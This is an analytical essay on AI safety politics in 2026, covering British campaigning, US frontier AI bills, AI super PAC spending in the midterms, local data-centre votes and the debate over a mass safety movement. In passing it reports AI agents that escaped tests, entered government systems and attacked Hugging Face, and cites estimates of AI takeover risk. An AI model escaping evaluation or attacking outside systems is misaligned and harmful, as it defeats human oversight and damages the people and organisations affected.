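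This is the closest that ControlAI has come to changing British law. Sobel's amendment had shown seven months earlier that the same bill could include emergency powers over AI, and ministers may have taken the idea from him. But Sobel wanted a power to shut systems down, while the government's clause mainly covered inspection and testing. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the ten gaps it found in Britain's safeguards.

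Burnham has also made AI a higher priority. He brought the AI minister into cabinet meetings, set up a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs, and wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Its main aims include human oversight, incident reporting and independent evaluation. But he told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and the government has no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He had discussed the plan with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the previous weekend.

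ControlAI can claim a large group of supporters, an amendment and a bill, but not the ban it wants. Its campaign probably made it easier for ministers to take AI seriously, but they may well have done so without it, given the events of summer and autumn 2026.

### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed very different answers to the dangers of frontier AI.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main measure |
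|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems |
| FRONTIER Act (July, revised in November) | Trahan (Democrat), with Obernolte (Republican) on the first version | Independent organisations would check models, without binding federal safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new department has written rules |
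| MONITOR Act (December) | Schiff (Democrat) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Specialist groups were prominent among FRONTIER's early supporters. Capitol Releases published statements supporting the bill from the Alliance for a Better Future and from Fathom, a non-profit that wants competing private organisations to check AI models. Fathom, which praised the July version, plausibly had some influence on the text, because the bill contains its central idea and the group had promoted a similar plan in California the year before. MONITOR also relies on independent organisations, so the idea has spread beyond one pair of sponsors.

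Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the superintelligence ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. That is much broader than the usual meaning, so the ban could cover many systems that few people would call superintelligent.

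The Kill Switch Act began with its two sponsors, and there is little sign of a mass campaign behind it. *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a petition on Resistbot, a service for writing to Congress, had 776 signatures toward a goal of 1,000. Lieu has become the bill's most energetic advocate, and he says Congress could pass it in the weeks before the new members arrive in January.

MONITOR and the SAFE AI draft come closest to what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies requested in their September letter, while FRONTIER lacks the binding standards they wanted. Other groups and several members of Congress wanted the same things, so the letter may not have been what persuaded the sponsors.

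In September, Republican leaders prevented any quick vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the danger a "hoax", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium on development would help China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted it would get much attention. The House left for a six-week recess without acting.

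The bills of late 2026 only partly fit Culpepper's prediction. The proposals became stronger as AI became more prominent, whereas the state bills of 2024 and 2025 became weaker before they reached a governor. But the new federal bills have not yet reached the final stage, as the state bills did. SB 1047 was also strong when Wiener introduced it, so a fair comparison must wait until companies have had a chance to change the federal bills in committee.

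### Did incidents move legislators more than campaigns did?

The timing strongly suggests that AI incidents push lawmakers to act. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agent's attack on Hugging Face. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI, writing that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about what these systems could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The British committee that found ten gaps in the law also cited agents that had escaped tests and entered government systems.

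The change had begun even earlier among Trump's officials. Bullock dates it to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before, officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and concentrated on preempting state laws. Mythos demonstrated a new capability, but it affected officials much as an accident would have, by giving them a concrete danger to consider.

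Most of the bills' content predates the incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in September 2025. FRONTIER came from the June draft, and Sobel proposed his shutdown powers in March. Lieu had signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction before ControlAI began its campaign. The Kill Switch Act would also have been difficult to write in the two days after OpenAI's announcement.

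The Act would not have covered the attack that made it newsworthy. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured tests. OpenAI's agent used an unreleased model and began its attack during a test, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The sponsors probably already had a bill and saw the attack as a good moment to introduce it, since a bill inspired by the attack would probably have covered such a case.

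The Senate rejected the moratorium, and California and New York passed their laws, before the agent attacks of 2026, so those incidents can't explain the earlier results. The results depended on organised opposition, persistent sponsors and governors willing to sign some kind of bill. The moratorium's defeat also shows that a campaign can win without a crisis when it only has to remove one clause from a bill already moving through the legislature.

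Warnings from company employees are another explanation, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Solender links several new bipartisan efforts to the week in September when current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. Narayan cited predictions by "both companies and employees" when he promised to legislate. The staff who spoke out had insiders' technical knowledge but used public pressure, and news of the agent attacks made their warnings more believable.

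Most likely, incidents and warnings determined when legislators acted, while advocates and sponsors had already prepared much of what the legislators proposed. Neither has been enough to pass a federal law. Legislators also have to keep pushing a bill after news coverage fades, which now looks easier for Lieu than for most. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, so from January he will help set the agenda of the House, which has to vote on his bill.

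## Did money or voters prevail in the 2026 US elections?

AI super PACs spent more than ever on the 2026 elections and got little for it. In their most expensive race, a Democratic primary in Manhattan, the candidate whom AI safety groups supported lost to another supporter of AI regulation. In November, the industry's side lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most, as well as nearly every local vote on data centres. Voters seem to have prevailed over money, but it is harder to tell whether AI was the reason, because Democrats won races across the country that night and the votes on data centres mostly concerned electricity, water and land.

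### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the money came from two networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It has few donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network had received $125 million in total from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together. Leading the Future passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

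Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. It also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a third that supports both. The non-profit above them, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It had passed about $24 million to the three super PACs by the eve of the election. It doesn't have to name its donors, so voters often can't find out who originally paid for an advertisement.

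Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that the group not use the money to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic (2026) announced the second half in July. For two months after the first gift, many news outlets assumed that it would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction only when asked about a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. By then the mistake had probably helped Public First, because it made the network look like a match for Leading the Future and may have attracted other donors.

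The restriction also matters less than it seems. Under tax rules, elections may not be the main activity of a non-profit like Public First Action, and lawyers usually take this to mean that they must account for less than half of its spending. By that reading, each dollar of Anthropic's money that the group spends on educating the public lets it spend nearly a dollar of someone else's on elections. The two activities are also hard to tell apart. One of the group's "educational" advertisements said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him.

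Neither network talked much about AI to voters. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for standing up to Trump's movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran messages for and against Trump, depending on the audience. A candidate's victory after such a campaign is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

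Together, the AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is a large sum for one industry, but less than 1% of the $11 billion spent on political advertising by late October, so it could have a noticeable effect only where the super PACs concentrated it.

### The race for New York's 12th District

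The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, concentrated their money on Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores was running for an open seat in Congress and promised to regulate AI there too. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that other groups, including one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, raised the total in his favour to about $19 million. By late October, spending on Bores's race accounted for 42% of what the two main networks had spent on primaries.

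Bores lost on 23 June. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gives Micah Lasher 39% of the vote, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, 11%. Lasher was the favourite. He had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, and benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

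The industry spent $8.1 million to defeat Leading the Future's main target, but the winner, Lasher, also supports regulating AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. In October he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The attacks may have decided the race. Late that night, Lasher had 40,106 votes and Bores had 35,822 (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026, *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*), so Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. An advertising campaign of that size could plausibly change so few votes. But the attacks also made Bores famous. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future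 got involved and that the backlash nearly put him in Congress. Calvin is not neutral, and Bores also had about $19 million of help, so nobody can say whether the attacks cost him votes overall.

The result was also disappointing for Public First, which spent about $420 for each vote Bores received. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

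Kovacevich thinks the two networks were trying to influence politicians more than voters. Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that it would attack them if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted to show that it would defend them. If so, the vote in Manhattan is a poor measure of success, and a better one is whether other politicians became more cautious. There is little sign that they did. On the same day as the Manhattan vote, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a primary for the Utah state senate after openly criticising AI money. By autumn, even Leading the Future had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

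### "Data Center Darline"

Among candidates in competitive November races, the AI industry spent the most on Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her. She was not an established champion of AI. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) attributes the spending to an industry desperate to keep its allies as the public turned against it.

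In an August debate, Graham said the country needed to build data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com and used the nickname throughout the campaign. A group supporting the Democrats ran an advertisement claiming that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign". The industry's support may therefore have lost Graham some votes as well as winning her others. The candidates were tied at 48% in a late October poll, and Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

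This is the best evidence from November that AI money had become a liability, but it is only one race. Graham had been in the Senate for less than four months, and Andrews also campaigned on living costs, health care and ending a war. In Kansas, the Republican senator Roger Marshall also lost, although AI groups spent only $81,000 to support him. Evidently, a Republican in a conservative state could lose in 2026 without much AI money behind them.

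### The revolt at OpenAI

Leading the Future's donors also came under pressure. The Brockmans had promised the super PAC $50 million and paid half. At the end of September, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to pay the rest because the gift had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, draws on internal messages to attribute the decision to employees. His account begins on 1 June, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed staff a preview of a blog post on the company's policy views. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also credit the staff, and say that Transformer's own reporting on the super PAC reportedly helped anger them. The explanation is convincing because it fits Brockman's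 remark about a distraction, although by then he could also see that the super PAC was doing badly.

OpenAI depends on researchers its rivals would gladly hire, so its staff can pressure its president in a way that voters can't. The staff used that influence over a political donation, not over how the company builds its models. Its withdrawal probably had little effect on the November results. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so lack of money was not its main problem.

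The effect on other donors may last longer. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. A spokesman for Ron Conway, an investor who gives heavily to Democrats, said that Conway regretted contributing. In October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

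### How safe seats inflate a win rate

A super PAC can report a high win rate without changing the result of any race by spending modest sums to support candidates who are almost certain to win. The clearest example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network and a model for the AI super PACs. A Fairshake spokesman said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the safe races from the competitive ones. Her totals differ slightly from Fairshake's.

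| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

The overall rate depends mostly on how many safe races the network enters:

overall win rate = share of safe races + (share of competitive races × win rate in competitive races)

Fairshake's win rate is 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.56), or about 0.91. If it had lost all 18 competitive races, its win rate would still have been 80%. Counting dollars is more informative than counting wins. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

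The AI networks also preferred safe seats in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that contested general election races had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October. Sledge's sources think the super PACs retreated because they had realised how unpopular AI was. That may be part of the explanation, but Kovacevich says the super PACs usually support incumbents, who mostly win anyway. Avoiding contested races could therefore have been their normal strategy, with New York as the exception.

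Spending on a safe candidate can still gain influence, because the candidate will be in Congress next year and may be grateful, or may worry about where the money will go next time. Such spending is closer to insider work than to persuading voters, and a win rate can't measure whether it succeeds. How those members later vote on AI bills would be a better measure.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also gives combined figures for the cryptocurrency and AI industries. The side they supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. This is a poor measure of how AI money alone fared, because more than $64 million of the combined spending was cryptocurrency money in a single contest, the Senate race in Ohio.

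### Party or AI policy?

The races where the AI networks themselves spent money are a better test. The table lists seven that Sataua or White identified as competitive or notable.

| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican), partly in the primary | – | Andrews (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $263,000 for Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts |
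| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | – | Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | – | Davis (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Marques (Republican), in the primary | Figures (Democrat) |
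| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Evans (Republican) | Rutinel (Democrat) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. But guessing that the Republican would lose, without knowing anything about AI, would have been right in six of the seven races. The Florida result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that voters were rewarding support for AI safety. The two networks opposed each other there, and Leading the Future's candidate, a Democrat already in Congress, won even though Public First spent more than three times as much.

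Seven races are too few to rule out an effect of AI policy, and journalists chose them because they were interesting. In at least four, some or all of the money supported the winning candidate in a primary, so it may have achieved its first aim. Still, the table fits a national swing to the Democrats better than a revolt against one network. A fairer test would compare Republicans whom AI groups supported with similar Republicans whom they ignored, and check which group lost more votes since the previous election.

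There is also little evidence that most voters were thinking about AI. A survey by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg reported in June, found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The incidents of July and the warnings of September may have raised its rank before November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger about data centres helped the Democrats in important races. That is more plausible than an effect of concern about AI safety, since candidates such as Andrews campaigned specifically on data centres.

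### What voters decided about data centres

Voters in some towns could give their opinion of the AI industry more directly, through local measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41 of these in ten states on 3 November, and the industry lost all but one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Fortune counted 45, also with a single win for the industry. That win was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, where roughly three quarters of voters rejected limits on large industrial projects (Political Wire, *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers*, 2026).

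Just over half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four places there that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power and five that banned all data centres. Illinois had seven measures, some of which were only advisory. The outright bans are the strongest form of public participation in this field so far, because voters made the decision themselves.

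A measure usually needs organised supporters to reach the ballot, so the places that voted were not a random sample. But the results match wider opinion. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their own area, and a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on building new ones.

These votes are very weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety. Someone might vote for a ban to keep bills down and have no opinion on whether the government should test frontier models. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names energy bills, land use and local control as the main concerns, while Trapnell adds water and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to a campaign against pollution that Black environmental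 organisers have run for years. Objections to electricity use apply equally to well-tested and dangerous models, and a company that can't build in Piqua, Ohio, can try another town.

Some voters probably had wider worries about AI. In a CNN poll in September, more than 75% of Americans expressed fears or concerns about its growth, and a local ballot was one of the few ways they could act on them. Enough bans would also make expanding computing power slower and more expensive, which would affect frontier AI whatever the voters intended. But 40 local votes are far too few to have that effect, since Ohio and Illinois each already have more than 200 data centres in operation.

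Opposing data centres didn't guarantee victory either. In Utah's June primaries, Karianne Lisonbee made a central issue of Representative Blake Moore's position on a huge proposed data centre. Moore declined to oppose the project but asked for local people to have a say over water, and he won.

The votes may still affect AI policy through how politicians interpret them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, with Democrats about to control Congress, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A committee that summons executives over electricity prices can also ask them about safety tests.

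### Rich donors on both sides

The data centre votes come closest to a contest between ordinary voters and the AI industry, while the races for Congress were partly fought between two groups of rich donors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million, and Larsen's group spent nearly $1 million on the primary of the Democrat who won in Colorado. In New York, the safety groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one but lost.

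It isn't clear which side spent more. Rogelberg's figures from June show safety groups outspending the industry's supporters by nearly $28 million to $22 million, but Rouhandeh's from late October show the industry's supporters ahead by $29 million to $21 million. The safety groups' total can't have fallen between June and October, so the two counts must classify some groups differently.

Public First's leader, Brad Carson, has said that his network needs less money than its rival because the public agrees with it. Polls support his claim about public opinion. But his network also paid for advertisements that didn't mention AI, so it was not always asking voters to act on that agreement. The money also doesn't divide neatly between AI companies and their critics. Hashim and Irwin report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors opposing Leading the Future, so both sides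 received money from people at OpenAI.

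## Should AI safety groups build a mass movement?

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how much to involve the public. Supporters of a mass movement think politicians will accept costly limits on AI only when many voters demand them. Opponents fear that a large movement would take up other causes, become tied to one party and damage the trust that experts have built with officials. AI protests have won press coverage and attracted new organisers, but there is little sign that any has changed a law or a company's plans. Evidence from other movements is more encouraging, though much of it comes from famous successes or shows only small changes in opinion.

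### The case for going to the public

Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until it is safe to continue. In 2023 she argued that AI safety groups relied on insider work mainly out of habit. They had formed when few outsiders took the danger seriously, and ChatGPT had changed that.

Elmore compared AI safety with animal welfare. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed an investment by Tyson Foods in a company that grows meat from cells, while the Humane League campaigned against Tyson. In Elmore's view, hostile campaigns give companies a reason to cooperate with milder groups. But AI companies have more reason to resist than meat producers do, because a pause would stop their main work, while a meat producer can treat its animals better and stay in business.

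She prefers "pause" to a more detailed demand because people understand it at once and politicians would find it hard to twist into something harmful. She argues that legislators can settle the details once they know what voters want. In American polls in 2023, between 51% and 61% of respondents favoured a pause.

Public support for caution has little effect while voters care more about other things. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more caution but don't yet consider it extremely important. He thinks that if they did, governments could stop the race to superintelligence fairly easily, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the work requires specialised machines worth tens of billions of dollars. He is probably right that a determined American government could stop the work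 within its own borders, but a lasting halt would also need China's agreement, which American voters can't supply.

Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) addresses the fear that the public would demand the wrong laws. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and adds that most mistakes would only slow development. Anyone who shares her view of the danger can accept a clumsy law, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely has good reason to worry about losing useful medicines and cheaper services.

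### Too many researchers?

A related argument is that the AI safety field has too few advocates. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, tried to persuade Congress to regulate frontier AI but struggled to find funding. In 2025 its director published a series of essays arguing that the field had about three researchers for every advocate in the United States and should have more advocates than researchers. AI companies keep most of the profit from releasing a model early, while other people bear most of the risk. He argued that more papers about that incentive won't change it but a law could, for example by requiring companies to consult an auditor or insurer before releasing their largest models.

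*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by Charbel of CeSIA, puts the American ratio of researchers to advocates at about 3.6 to one. He estimates that some 500 people worldwide work on AI safety outside technical research. If the American ratio holds everywhere, about 110 of them are advocates, and about 140 researchers would have to move into advocacy to reach the equal numbers he favours. The ratio is only a rough guide, because many researchers at think tanks also brief officials. But the field is small, with about 45 non-technical organisations, while Charbel notes that the Climate Action Network alone has more than 2,500 member organisations.

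Charbel's essay is often relevant to the argument for a mass movement, but he mainly wants advocates to persuade the 100 to 1,000 officials, advisers and journalists with the most influence over AI policy. He places policymakers on a scale from knowing that serious people are worried to defending safety even when it hurts them politically. When he wrote, forty members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but he counted only about three at the top of the scale.

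The number of members of Congress discussing the subject had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, it would pass half of Congress in about fifteen months, which is faster than one would expect if political will were not growing. But talking about a danger is much easier than voting to limit it, and a trend that starts from a handful of people seldom continues unchanged.

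Charbel cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of AI taking control from people at about 45% if companies and governments continue much as they are, and at about 19% under an international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He had earlier put the second figure at 7%, so his estimates are far from settled. People disagree about strategy partly because they disagree about the size of the danger. The same proportional cut in risk is 26 percentage points for someone who accepts the 45%, but only about half a point for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

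Charbel also accuses his own side of hiding its views. He says some think tanks' staff discuss extinction freely with him, but almost all of these think tanks are vague about it in public. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. An official who adopts a recommendation without knowing the reason for it can't defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

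Some researchers have already turned to public communication. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI safety group Palisade Research, decided that research was plentiful and the field needed people to explain it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He appeared in a video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, which has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Views don't measure how many people were persuaded, but a technical paper on AI risk is unlikely to reach as many voters.

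### Capture by other grievances

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, is the best-known critic of a mass movement, but he does not think insider influence still works either. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he argued in early 2025 that insiders had succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew little about AI and welcomed expert advice. Two years later, politicians thought they understood the subject, and the experts had taken sides in public fights such as the one over California's SB 1047.

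Leicht argues that insiders can still win quietly if they ask for measures that impose little burden. Congress often passes modest bipartisan measures that attract no attention, but when a measure imposes a heavy burden, one party has a reason to publicize and attack it. This supports the insiders' belief that an incident-reporting rule can pass where a ban on development would fail. It also shows the weakness of their approach, because the measures most likely to stop a dangerous model impose a heavy burden on somebody.

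In Transformer, Leicht predicted that a mass movement would be "captured by reductive overtones". People seldom march about extinction alone, so organisers would recruit people angry about data centres, lost jobs or harm to children, who would then expect the movement to fight for their causes. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that such allies would overwhelm the original cause. His example was the water use of data centres, where the two sides can't even agree on the facts.

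Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing groups for the advocacy organisation Humans First, replies that Congress will write laws on AI whether or not safety groups take part. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that job losses and surveillance are symptoms of the same problem as extinction risk, because in each case a few unaccountable executives hold too much power. This gives people with these concerns good reason to oppose the same executives, but they would still need different laws. For example, a rule that makes AI companies pay displaced workers would not keep an uncontrollable model off the market.

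AI safety groups have already formed alliances with organisations outside their field. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on 20 October 2026, including the safety group Stop the AI Race, the Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The walkout's central demand was to freeze AI, so safety groups did not drop their main request to gain these partners, though most of the partners were on the left.

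*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) treats AI safety groups and "AI populists" as separate political camps. The populists think the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself, and want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. In November, all ten candidates targeted by two populist groups lost, but nine of them were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

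The populists' plan would produce the division that PauseAI's American branch most wants to prevent, though these results make it tempting for safety groups. Felix de Simone, one of the branch's organisers, told Transformer that the movement must avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs". A frontier AI law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so a movement that made safety a purely Democratic cause could win elections and still fail to pass such a law.

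### One coalition and a lot of money

In *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, Leicht called the safety measures in the draft Great American AI Act a real gain and criticised safety groups for rejecting the draft because it would have overridden state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors. Leicht wrote that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety merits and that one ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children.

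Leicht attributes this to the promises safety groups had made to their allies. Most members of the coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. He expected the attack on Trahan to frighten other politicians away from proposing compromises.

Events since then partly contradict Leicht. Trahan kept working on the subject, and the safety groups probably got better terms from her by holding out. But the bill lost its Republican co-author because of those terms, as Leicht would have predicted.

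Leicht is also wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about state laws. In 2025 he advised safety groups not to use up their credibility on them. California and New York then passed frontier AI laws, and by his own account the federal draft borrowed from the most ambitious state laws.

Leicht's more recent worry is about money. Employees of AI companies are becoming very rich as their companies go public, and many want to spend some of their wealth on safety. Only a few organisations can take that much money, so Leicht expects it to flow through the same networks, tie the cause to those networks' alliances and give opponents an easy target. He says heavy spending in the Manhattan primary made some politicians avoid AI altogether.

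Leicht wants many separate groups that can speak to hawkish Republicans, moderate Democrats and left-wing populists in their own terms, including groups that call for a pause, if donors believe in them. He and Elmore partly agree, since both want several kinds of organisation at once, but Leicht doesn't want them to campaign as a single movement. He admits that it is undemocratic to worry so much about representing rich donors' views faithfully. A movement with many small donors would avoid that objection, which is one of the better arguments for building one.

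### What happened in other movements?

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops achieved something close to what PauseAI wants. In *Go Mobilize?* (2023), Charlie Harrison examined their protests for lessons about pausing AI. Shipments of American GM soya reached Europe in 1996, the year Britain admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Activists destroyed trial crops, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. From late 1998 until 2004, the EU approved no new GM crops.

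The case shows that protest can contribute to a halt even when the technology has caused no known disaster. But it is a single case, and mad cow disease had already made Europeans distrust official assurances about food. Shoppers could also easily refuse GM products, which gave supermarkets a strong reason to act before governments did. AI campaigners have no equally easy way to apply pressure. American farmers also kept planting GM crops throughout, and most AI safety groups would not be satisfied with a pause that left one large country free to continue.

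Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade. Its organisers combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support and won against a business on which much of the economy depended. It took them 20 years to end the trade and about 30 more to abolish slavery. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can use the same method, but they would have to succeed much faster.

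A 2025 report by Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, concluded that most advocacy on AI had been "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It suggested that social movements might suit a technology that changes quickly and affects many parts of life. Cathy Rogers, one of its authors, told Transformer that the climate movement had benefited from using many tactics to pursue one agreed goal. AI campaigners also use many tactics, but they haven't agreed on a goal, since screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and people worried about extinction want different things. The report draws its lessons from other causes, so it can't measure how well those lessons would work for AI.

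Researchers have also studied the radical flank effect, meaning how a radical group helps or harms more moderate ones. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said they had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Energy prices were also rising sharply at the time, which alone would have interested people in insulation, so nobody can tell how much of the attention the protesters caused.

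A later study surveyed the same people twice, which gives better evidence than a single poll. Researchers connected with Social Change Lab questioned about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to increase their support. But the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, and a small rise in support for a well-known charity doesn't show that protests lead to new laws.

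Experiments on persuasion give another reason for modest expectations. Charbel cites field trials that Kalla and Broockman published in 2020, in which canvassers talked to American voters about groups such as unauthorised immigrants. Arguments alone had no measurable effect. When the canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and avoided judging them, attitudes shifted by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. If opinion follows a bell curve and starts evenly divided, that shift moves about three people in a hundred to the other side.

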